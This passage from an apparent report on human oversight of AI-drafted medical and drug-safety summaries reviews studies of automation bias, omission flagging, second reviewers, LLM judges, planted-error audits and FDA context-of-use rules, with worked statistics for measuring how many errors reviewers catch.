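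Studies with patient records have found little effect on speed. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) gave eight physicians a questionnaire about patients with heart failure. The physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes with an AI summary that listed its source notes and 10.30 minutes with the record alone. Their accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it, and neither difference was significant. The physicians valued the references but relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. One suggestion was to show each reference when the reader hovers over it, to avoid scrolling to the bottom.

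In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 reports that paired each section of text with a chart. They found the information easily, but reviews took as long as before because they still had to check everything. Such thorough checking is desirable for safety, even if the system was bought to save time.

A more basic limitation of links is that an omitted fact, such as the hospital stay in the fainting case, has no statement to link from.

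### Marking doubtful passages and likely omissions

Software can also direct the reviewer's attention by marking passages that are likely to be wrong, though the effect depends on the level of detail at which it marks them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marks on individual words and word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them find its errors. Marks on the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. One possible reason is that people treat the marks as a finished check and trust whatever is unmarked.

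Marking the source as well as the draft can reveal omissions. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model scores every source sentence for how important it is and how likely the summary is to have left it out. The system highlights sentences that score high enough on both. The researchers set the cut-offs using documents with known omissions, so that on average no more than a chosen share of omissions, such as 15%, goes unmarked. The system also flags summary sentences that the source does not seem to support.

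Three clinicians tested it in 75 reviews, about half of them with the marks:

| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that the clinician or the software highlighted | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79% includes omissions that the software marked but the clinician may have ignored, so it is less impressive than it looks. The clinicians' own improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.08). An automated check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without the marks, so the marks may have alerted clinicians to more omissions without improving the final text.

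The false alarms are hard to count. Only 17.7% of the sentences the system marked were true omissions according to the AI-generated answer key, but the same was true of only 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights. Either the clinicians were also wrong most of the time or the key was too strict. On long documents, the system had to mark 62 to 72% of the source to meet its target, so the reviewer still has to read most of it.

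A ranked list of suspected omissions limits how much a reviewer has to read. *OmitEHR* (2026) produced ten suspected omissions for each of 25 hospital summaries. At least one of two clinicians confirmed 56% of them as clinically meaningful, and both confirmed 28%. A reviewer would therefore dismiss between four and seven suggestions out of ten, depending on how strictly she judged them. That seems tolerable where a missing fact can hurt someone, but a list of ten leaves out any further omissions.

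### Training

The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores despite a 20-hour course. The nudge trial required physicians to have at least ten hours of training, and the nudge still improved their results, so the training had left room for improvement. Untrained physicians might still have done worse. An older approach, cognitive forcing, teaches people to stop and question their first diagnosis. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which it did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

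Practice at finding planted errors helped people in the search experiments by Becker and colleagues, and it may work better than lessons about bias. An organisation can test its training by giving it to half of its reviewers, then having all of them review the same planted errors before the other half is trained. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 70% to 85% in the share of planted errors caught, it would need about 120 independent reviews of planted errors in each group.

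### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both will miss 30% and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, for two reviewers with the same miss rate *m*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With *m* at 30% and a correlation of 0.3, about 15% of errors pass both.

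Two reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easy errors and 50% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Each reviewer misses 30% overall, but both miss (1% + 25%) / 2 = 13%, more than the 9% expected if their misses were unrelated. Engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

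Their paper applies the idea to a clinician and an AI model that act as checks on each other. Before adopting a model, a hospital would have clinicians assess a set of cases without AI, run the model on the same cases and score both. Each case then falls into one of four groups, shown here with the paper's made-up figures for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
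| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, so the 15 shared errors are roughly twice as many as expected. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected number.

That threshold looks too strict. In this example the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, so it could be a very useful second reader despite the overlap. The test also needs a lot of data. By the paper's calculation, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The number of serious errors that both make is probably a better basis for the decision than the ratio of that number to the number expected by chance.

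The 80 cases help only if somebody recognises that the model is right in those and wrong in the other 60 disagreements. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second clinician who has not been involved. In the example, that means at least 140 extra reviews, far fewer than the 1,000 needed for a second clinician to check every case.

An AI summary that omits a hospital stay can mislead two reviewers in the same way, so it makes sense for the second to work from the source documents without seeing the draft or the first reviewer's decision. Separate reviews also let the organisation estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. However, a second reviewer means paying another salary and handling more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound drafts, independently of the other, and any objection stops a draft, they will stop 19% of sound drafts.

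### Automated checkers

Software can act as the second reviewer, either by applying fixed rules or by asking another AI model (an AI judge) whether the work is correct. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested both methods on AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated patient record system. Ghafouri made copies of 193 correct action sequences, planted one fault in each copy, and gave the copies to a rule-based checker and six AI judges.

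| Planted fault | Number | Caught by rules | Caught by a majority of AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Stated value contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but missing | 60 | 100% | 90% |
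| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority of judges caught 97% of the faults because they missed different ones. The rules did not check codes at all, but the judges caught every wrong code. Adding more judges helped much less because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

For seven of the eight types of fault, at least one of the two methods caught each example. The roughly one dozen faults that both methods missed must therefore all have been of the eighth type, values that contradicted the record, which puts the combined detection rate for that type at about 80%. This type is also the most similar to a wrong date or test result in an AI-written summary, so the overall 97% is too optimistic for document review.

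Omissions are likely to be harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges have trouble noticing facts that a clinical note leaves out. A judge has to work out everything that should be in the note before it can confirm that nothing is missing. The paper also describes another study in which models caught inserted errors six to seven times as often as omissions.

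The judges' accuracy depended heavily on what they could see. When Ghafouri showed them only the agent's final answer, they flagged about 56% of the correct sequences and could not tell them from faulty ones. When they also saw the actions and the data from the patient record, false alarms fell to 6–8%. Adding the agent's own reasoning made them worse at catching misstated values. In a test with restaurant recommendations, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Accuracy*) found that more detailed accounts of the AI's checks raised one judge's rejection rate for correct recommendations from 58% to 96%. The rates for two judges using more advanced models barely changed. Both studies suggest giving the checker the source and leaving out the AI's description of how careful it was.

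When errors are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false warnings. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of sequences contained a fault, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real. She could not measure the rules' false alarms fairly because she had used the same rules to select the correct sequences. The rules may also work less well on faults that their writers did not anticipate.

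No person took part in this experiment, so it does not show how reviewers respond to the warnings. They might dismiss a real warning after many false ones, or check a draft less carefully when it has none. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, detection of the cancers that the AI left unmarked fell from 71% to 39%. If document reviewers behaved the same way and caught 90% of flagged errors, a checker would have to flag more than about 63% of errors to improve their overall detection rate. Their rate would rise from 71% to about 80% if the checker flagged 80% of errors, but fall to 57% if it flagged only 35%, as the AI judges did with misstated values. A test of a checker should therefore have reviewers work with the warnings switched on, and include errors that the checker fails to flag.

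## Checking review quality after deployment

A test measures how well certain reviewers checked one system's drafts over a few days or weeks. The organisation then relies on the result for months, while the staff, the workload and the system change. The organisation needs a way to check during daily work whether reviewers still catch serious errors.

### Why a test result may not last

Workload is one reason to check review quality after deployment. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which busy airport screeners became worse at detecting threats after ten minutes. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. If a drug safety officer checks summaries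 all day, a test of 20 cases in the morning does not measure how well she checks her 80th case in the afternoon.

After hundreds of sound drafts, a reviewer may gradually stop opening the source documents. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) advise health systems to monitor for over-reliance, loss of skill and complacency, and ask whether clinicians will start to imitate the AI's errors. If the model improves, its errors become rarer and so easier to miss (the low prevalence effect).

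A new model version can change the kinds of error as well as their number. An early summarisation tool at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, could not process a whole patient record at once, so it worked from summaries of summaries and often confused the order of events. Newer models can process more text at once and do not need this workaround. After a switch to a newer model, reviewers who had learned to check the dates would still be looking for the old version's mistakes.

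### What the logs can hide

Most review software records how much reviewers edit, how often they reject a draft and how long they take. These figures are easy to collect, but each has more than one explanation.

Many edits do not correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 notes and found that clinicians often restructured and condensed the drafts, for instance by shortening or removing details of a patient's social circumstances. A low number of edits is also hard to interpret. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to each AI-written note and deleted none. The drafts may have contained few false statements, or the doctors may not have looked for them. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that revisions fell from 1.36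 to 1.26 after physicians began using AI, and takes this as a sign that the AI did not harm the documentation. But less careful supervision would also reduce revisions, and the change did not differ significantly from the change in the group without AI.

The rejection rate has the same problem. In this invented example, each draft contains at most one serious error, and reviewers reject and correct every error they notice:

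| | At launch | Later, with a better model | Later, with less careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 5% | 1.3% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 22% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| All drafts rejected | 5.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Errors released per 10,000 drafts | 100 | 26 | 390 |

The rejection rate halves in both cases, but one organisation releases 15 times as many errors as the other.

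Average review times can mislead because different people handle different work. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency clinicians spent 22 seconds less editing each note with AI than without it. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared notes by the same 164 clinicians, who took a median of 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without. Review times are more useful for finding reviews that were too short to be real, since nobody can check a three-page letter in 15 seconds. A long review is weak evidence of a careful one, because the reviewer may have been doing something else for part of that time.

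Complaints arrive late and only about errors that somebody discovers. In the fainting case, the pharmacist never sees the company's record, so she cannot complain that it omits the hospital stay. Reviewers' feedback also leaves out errors they did not notice. Stanford (2026) reported that AI-written hospital summaries were safe in a live pilot. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes the pilot as involving 11 physicians over ten weeks. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, the physicians reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, and generally rated the risk as low. That is encouraging, but they may have missed other errors.

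### Fewer edits and more inaccuracies at NYU Langone

The best evidence against using edits to measure quality comes from *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025). The study used 100 admissions to NYU Langone's general medicine wards, each lasting four to eight days. Each admission had two accounts of the hospital stay, one by the physicians and one by AI. Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) spent ten minutes reading the patient's record, then had three minutes to improve each account, aiming to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of false statements. The researchers did not tell them which account AI had written.

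The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the physicians' drafts. Eight attending physicians (senior hospital doctors) then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin, and made 200 ratings. They judged that the physicians' version had fewer false statements in 26% of ratings and the AI's version in 9.5%, with no difference in the rest. They also rated the AI's versions as more complete, and overall quality did not differ significantly.

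An organisation that looked only at edits would have concluded that the AI drafts were better. Small and colleagues take the lower edit rate as a sign of higher quality, which may be fair for completeness but is wrong for accuracy. The rate was lower partly because the team had designed the AI's instructions around the standard the residents were applying, so the AI drafts needed less reorganising. The edit rate also counts changed characters regardless of their meaning. Changing "no fracture" to "a fracture" alters two characters, or 0.1% of a 2,000-character summary, while polishing a clumsy paragraph can alter hundreds.

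The attending physicians rated only the edited versions, so the study does not show whether residents missed a larger share of the errors in AI drafts or whether those drafts contained more errors to begin with. Subramanian and Rosner add that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too short to find subtle errors. Most of the differences in accuracy were slight, nobody assessed whether they could harm a patient, and the models dated from 2023. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the hospital has since linked every fact in a summary to its source note and plans a randomised trial of the tool's effect on note quality and writing time.

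### What the Dartmouth analysis measured

No clinician edited an AI draft in a much larger study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). The study used about 144,000 of its 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their clinicians to train models, and its three test sets contained 700 messages in total. The hospital system does not allow the models to be used on live messages. Dartmouth's announcement of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, warned that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing a reply. Because it described an analysis of 146,000 conversations, it can give the impression that physicians edited 146,000 drafts.

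The researchers instead predicted how a clinician would edit a draft. They took a clinician's reply to a message, had a model draft its own reply to the same message, and used another AI model to match the two replies sentence by sentence. Anything found only in the clinician's reply counted as an expected addition, and anything found only in the draft counted as an expected deletion. They combined the additions and deletions into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the clinician would change nothing.

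The best model scored 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. The researchers interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing. On 300 real messages, three smaller models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14, depending on how the researchers had adapted them. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24. A low score therefore often reflects differences in how competent people would reply rather than an error.

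The analysis does identify a weakness that an edit log could miss. Clinicians asked about symptoms in an estimated 36% of their replies, while models without special adaptation did so in 2%. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. If a hurried reviewer approved the AI's reply unchanged, the log would show a draft that needed no correction.

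Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the announcement gave no data on patient outcomes, adverse events, response times or measured clinician time. The study therefore cannot show whether AI drafts save work or whether reviewers catch errors in them. Small and colleagues observed real edits, but in a simulated task, so neither study measured review in daily practice.

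### Planted errors in live queues

Planted errors avoid the main weakness of the logs, because the organisation knows how many there were to find. Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for years. Software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

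Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images of prohibited items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software aimed to plant an item in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted items also did better in the covert tests. But screeners detected the real items in only 79% of covert tests, a lower rate than for planted items. The detection rate for errors planted in live work is therefore better for comparing reviewers, or the same team over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

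One likely reason is that some planted items look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 600 such images and found a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of them. The screeners studied by Buser and colleagues also found more planted items over the years. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. An organisation that reuses planted errors will face the same uncertainty if its reviewers start to catch more of them.

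A forensic laboratory in Houston provides a closer parallel to document review. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory's quality staff invented cases, with names, addresses and police paperwork, and mixed them with real ones. Analysts completed 901 of these cases satisfactorily and recognised only 51 as tests. They spotted some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat. In one test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, a fault outside the analysis itself. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so an announced test might have missed this fault.

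Planting errors is easier to justify as a way to measure review quality than as a way to improve it. In two laboratory experiments on breast screening, Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserted test cases changed how readily people reported a tumour, but found no convincing evidence that the cases made people better at telling tumours from healthy tissue than a system with two screeners did.

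### Keeping planted errors under control

The most serious risk is that a planted error reaches a patient or a regulator. If testers alter a real draft, the software should keep the original, block release of the altered version, and have the reviewer check the original afterwards. If they invent a whole case, the release system must recognise it and block its release. Houston's laboratory registered its invented fingerprint donors only in a local database, and chose types of crime that would not trigger a search of state or federal records. Before planting any errors, the organisation should deliberately approve a few altered drafts and confirm that the software blocks their release. It should also exclude urgent cases from these tests, because a second review takes time.

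The European Union's aviation security rules are a useful model for record-keeping. Every screener logs in under a unique identifier, the system keeps individual results for at least 12 months, and a named administrator manages its settings, which only authorised people can change. A document review system would also need to store both versions of the draft, the reviewer's response and when the software removed the error. These records also help protect reviewers. When Houston's analysts reported an unexpected result, the cause was always a mistake in preparing the test, such as a cocaine sample that the quality staff had contaminated with methamphetamine.

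Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, but not where or when. The EU rules forbid any sign beforehand that an item is a test and require a message afterwards, whether or not the screener found it. Houston's laboratory gave analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a test case and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess. The reward helped the quality staff make better test cases, but it also made analysts more alert to the programme. A drug company might prefer to ask officers to report suspected tests without paying them for it, so that they look for errors in the summary instead of signs of a test.

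EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff based on their scores. Punishing someone over a few planted errors would be unfair. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences, took 214 images on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. A reviewer who sees one planted error each working day would need about ten months to reach 214. Until then, a low score is a reason to offer a longer test or more training, not to cut someone's pay. The review team's combined score becomes useful much sooner.

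### Re-reviewing a sample

Planted errors show only how reviewers handle mistakes the testers thought of. To find other mistakes, the organisation can give a random sample of cases to a second reviewer, who sees the source and the original draft but not the first reviewer's changes or decision. The sample should include drafts the first reviewer edited, since the edited summaries at NYU Langone still contained errors.

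In some Houston firearms cases, a second examiner works without seeing the first examiner's notes. The two examiners initially reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 such cases and resolved all eight by discussion. Some of those differences might have gone unnoticed if the second examiner had seen the notes.

Two independent reviews also allow an estimate of the errors that both people missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 serious errors in the sample, the second finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30 errors, or 80%. If she found 80% of all errors, there must be 40 / 0.8 = 50. In general, the estimated total is

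(errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

In this example, the estimated total is (40 × 30) / 24 = 50 errors. Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so about four were missed by both. The first reviewer, whose decisions normally take effect, missed about ten. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 46 to about 55.

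The calculation assumes that errors the first reviewer misses are no harder for the second to find than those the first catches. Suppose the AI had also left out 20 hospital stays in the same sample, all mentioned only in attachments that neither reviewer opened. The first reviewer would still find 40 errors and the second 30, with 24 found by both, so the estimate would still be 50. The true total would be 70, and the reviewers would together have missed 24 errors instead of four.

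The estimate can be too low even if every error is possible to find. Suppose two reviewers check work with 40 easy errors, of which each finds 90%, and 40 hard ones, of which each finds 30%. Each reviewer finds 48 errors, including 36 that both find. The formula estimates 64 errors in total, with four missed by both reviewers, but there are actually 80, with 20 missed by both. The easy errors increase the overlap, which makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

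People seem to overlook the same things. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts and checked whether six physicians had included the missing items in notes they wrote by hand. In 21 of 36 cases, the physicians had left out the same item. The paper concludes that the items were probably not critical for safety. That may be right, but agreement between physicians does not prove it. The organisation can check for errors that both reviewers missed by having an expert spend much longer on a small part of the sample and open every attachment. It should treat the two-reviewer estimate as a minimum unless the expert finds nothing new.

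### When to reduce checks and when to restore them

A high detection rate can justify fewer second reviews, but not removing the first. If a model makes a serious error in 1% of drafts and reviewers catch and correct 99% of those errors, one error gets through in 10,000 drafts, compared with 100 if nobody reviewed them. An organisation that wants to release some drafts unreviewed needs evidence that the drafts themselves are good enough.

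It should fix the conditions for reducing checks before it sees the results. Reasonable ones might be:

- Re-review a smaller sample only after reviewers have caught 59 independent planted errors of each serious type without a miss, which shows a detection rate above 95%.
- Stop reviewing every draft in a narrow, low-risk category only after experts have compared about 3,000 drafts with their sources and found no serious error. That puts the error rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Drafts that could contain a never event should stay under full review.
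- Reduce one check at a time, and never stop planting errors and re-reviewing samples altogether, because a later decline would then go unnoticed.

Full review should resume as soon as the model, its instructions or the type of input changes, and continue until the new arrangement passes its own test. It should also resume if a never event gets through, the workload rises above the tested level, or monitoring detects out-of-context use.

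Organisations need a numerical trigger for responding to a decline in detection, since even good reviewers miss some planted errors. Suppose a team reviews 40 planted errors a month and the organisation restores full review if the team misses five or more. If the true detection rate is 95%, chance will set off this trigger in about 5% of months. If detection has fallen to 80%, the trigger will be set off in about 92% of months. These figures assume independent results, so an organisation with only a few reviewers should expect more false triggers.

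Restoring full review protects only future records. The organisation also has to re-examine the records it has released since the last satisfactory check, looking first for the type of error that reviewers missed. If drug safety officers have been overlooking hospital stays since a model update in March, the company has to reopen the cases it has classed as non-serious since then. Some may already be past the 15-day deadline.

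## Stating the approved context of use in testable terms

A detection rate holds only for the conditions of the test, so an organisation has to describe those conditions precisely enough for staff to tell whether a particular use meets them. A draft FDA framework is a useful starting point.

### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information for decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. These include the FDA's own decisions and those that companies make to comply with its rules, for example on manufacturing or side effect reports. The framework has seven steps:

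1. Define the question of interest, which is the specific question the AI will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, how people will use its output, and what other evidence they will consider.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is reliable enough for this context. The higher the risk, the stricter the pass marks and the more detail the FDA may request.
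5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate. If it is not, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add controls, change the model, or narrow or abandon the context of use.

The framework does not cover drug discovery, or AI that only makes work more efficient, such as by drafting a regulatory submission, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A company could hardly rely on the efficiency exclusion for a system that summarises side effect reports. The system saves time, but it can delay a safety report by omitting a hospital stay. A hospital that drafts discharge summaries with AI is outside the framework but can still use its method.

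The guidance is not binding, and no final version seems to exist. The FDA's entry in a federal database still described it as a draft in July 2026, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the drug guidances added between January and 20 October 2026. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departure of several senior officials has made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. A final version may have a different title, since the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

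### Influence and consequence

Model risk depends on two ratings. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The FDA illustrates them with two invented drugs:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which trial participants can go home after a dose, because their risk of a life-threatening reaction is low? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
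| Context of use | The model alone decides, from participants' characteristics and laboratory values | The model checks images of every vial, and staff separately measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The FDA calls model risk a "combination" of the influence and consequence ratings and shows it on a grid, without a formula for multiplying them. Multiplying them could be misleading. On scales from 1 to 5, an influence of 1 and a consequence of 5 give the same product as the reverse, although the first use could kill someone and the second could not.

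### How the reviewer enters the rating

A company could argue that its drug safety system has little influence because an officer checks every summary. This resembles the argument for Drug B in the FDA's draft, where a separate measurement lowers influence, but the draft gives no example in which human review does so.

The staff who measure Drug B's vials get a result that doesn't depend on the model's output, while an officer who reads an AI summary may adopt its mistakes. But measuring a sample of vials can still miss rare errors. A random sample of 20 would almost certainly include an underfilled vial if 30% of the batch were underfilled, but would include one only about 2% of the time if the rate were one in 1,000.

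Suppose the model omits a hospital stay from 100 of 10,000 summaries. If officers catch and correct 95% of these omissions, the company releases five faulty summaries. If they catch and correct 40%, it releases 60. In both cases an officer reviews every summary, so the company could describe the model's influence as low.

This reasoning is circular. The company assumes its officers are effective, so it gives the model a lower risk rating. The lower rating then justifies a smaller test, which is less likely to reveal that the officers miss errors.

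To avoid this, the company can first rate the model's influence as if nobody reviewed the output, and use that rating to decide how rigorously to test the reviewers. It can lower the rating afterwards if the test results support it. Many drafting tools would then start with a high influence rating, but where a mistake would do little harm, the low consequence keeps the overall risk down.

Testers can also measure the AI's influence directly by comparing decisions made with wrong AI output to decisions made with no AI output, the same comparison used to detect automation bias. By that measure, the AI in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues had considerable influence, even though a qualified person made every decision.

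When the context of use includes a human in the loop, the FDA recommends evaluating the human and the AI as a team rather than the model alone. It does not specify a method or a minimum detection rate. Companies generally keep their drug safety procedures on file instead of submitting them, so the FDA might see the results of this evaluation only during an inspection.

The same assumption could affect how medical devices are regulated. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists supervised action as less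 independent than fully autonomous action. Supervision reduces risk only if the supervisor notices when something goes wrong.

### Intended use of a device

The intended use of a medical device is the purpose for which its manufacturer offers it, and it helps to determine whether US law treats a product as a device at all. A context of use is usually narrower and concerns one question in one setting. For example, a manufacturer might sell software for marking suspected bleeding on adult head scans. A hospital might approve it only for emergency scans that a radiologist reads within an hour. Using it on routine scans would then be consistent with the intended use but outside the hospital's approved context. (Terms vary, and the EU's draft Annex 22 uses "intended use" for something close to the FDA's context of use.)

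Generative AI makes the boundaries of an approved use harder to draw. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is concerned that these devices can accept open-ended inputs and perform several subtasks. A physician can type a question about an insulin dose into the same box she uses to request a discharge summary. There is also little precedent. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

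### Whether the clinician can check the advice

Software that advises clinicians is not a device under US law if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, gives the agency's current interpretation of these criteria.

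For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended user and patients, the necessary inputs, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and which of the patient's data are missing. In one example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram but does not adequately disclose which information it took from the patient's record. The software meets the other three criteria, but it is still a device because the clinician cannot check its reasoning.

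In the guidance, the FDA also warns of automation bias. It believes urgency worsens this bias, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion. The only source it cites for the effect of urgency is a 2004 conference paper. The effect is plausible, but flawed advice also lowered scores in the trial in Pakistan, where physicians had more than 12 minutes per case. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

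The fourth criterion concerns whether a clinician could check the advice, so meeting it does not show that clinicians do check it or catch the errors. The FDA mentions only that some developers may need to test usability. If software meets all four criteria, the FDA also does not oversee it as a device, so a hospital may itself have to measure how often clinicians catch errors.

### Turning a vague approval into conditions

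Suppose a hospital has approved an AI system that "supports clinicians with documentation". Almost any use would fit this description, including writing a prescription. A condition is testable if two people who independently review the same case, using facts the hospital records, agree on whether the case meets it.

The FDA's guidance on decision support has a useful way of writing such conditions. It describes an acceptable use, then changes one feature to make it unacceptable. For instance, the FDA does not plan to enforce device rules on software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation for a clinician to finalise. It would regulate the same software as a device if the software also analysed the image. In the transcript of a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials name the criterion that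 each changed version fails. Software that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours, for example, fails the fourth criterion.

A hospital can write its own conditions in the same way:

1. Start from the conditions of the reviewer test.
2. Replace general words with facts that someone can look up, such as "aged 18 or over on admission" instead of "adult".
3. Write a permitted case for each condition, then change one fact to create a forbidden case.
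4. Find a case on which reasonable people would disagree, decide it, and record the reason.

The table applies this method to a system that drafts discharge summaries. The hospital and its rules are invented.

| Condition | Permitted | Forbidden | Borderline case and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: describe what happened during the hospital stay | Summarising treatment for pneumonia | Suggesting a new insulin dose | Restating a follow-up plan from a specialist's note. Permitted, because a clinician has already chosen the plan. |
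| Input type: typed notes and laboratory results from the hospital's own records | A typed ward note | A scanned letter | A typed note containing text that software extracted from a scan. Forbidden, because the test did not cover extraction errors. |
| Language: English | A note in English | A note in Spanish | An English note that quotes the patient in Spanish. Permitted only if the note also gives the meaning in English. |
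| Patient group: aged 18 or over on admission, on a general medical ward | A 70-year-old on the ward | A 16-year-old on the ward | A patient who turns 18 during the stay. Forbidden, because the age on admission counts. |
| User: the discharging physician, who has passed the hospital's test with planted errors | A ward physician who has passed | A student using that physician's login | A temporary physician who passed a test at another hospital. Forbidden until they pass this hospital's test. |
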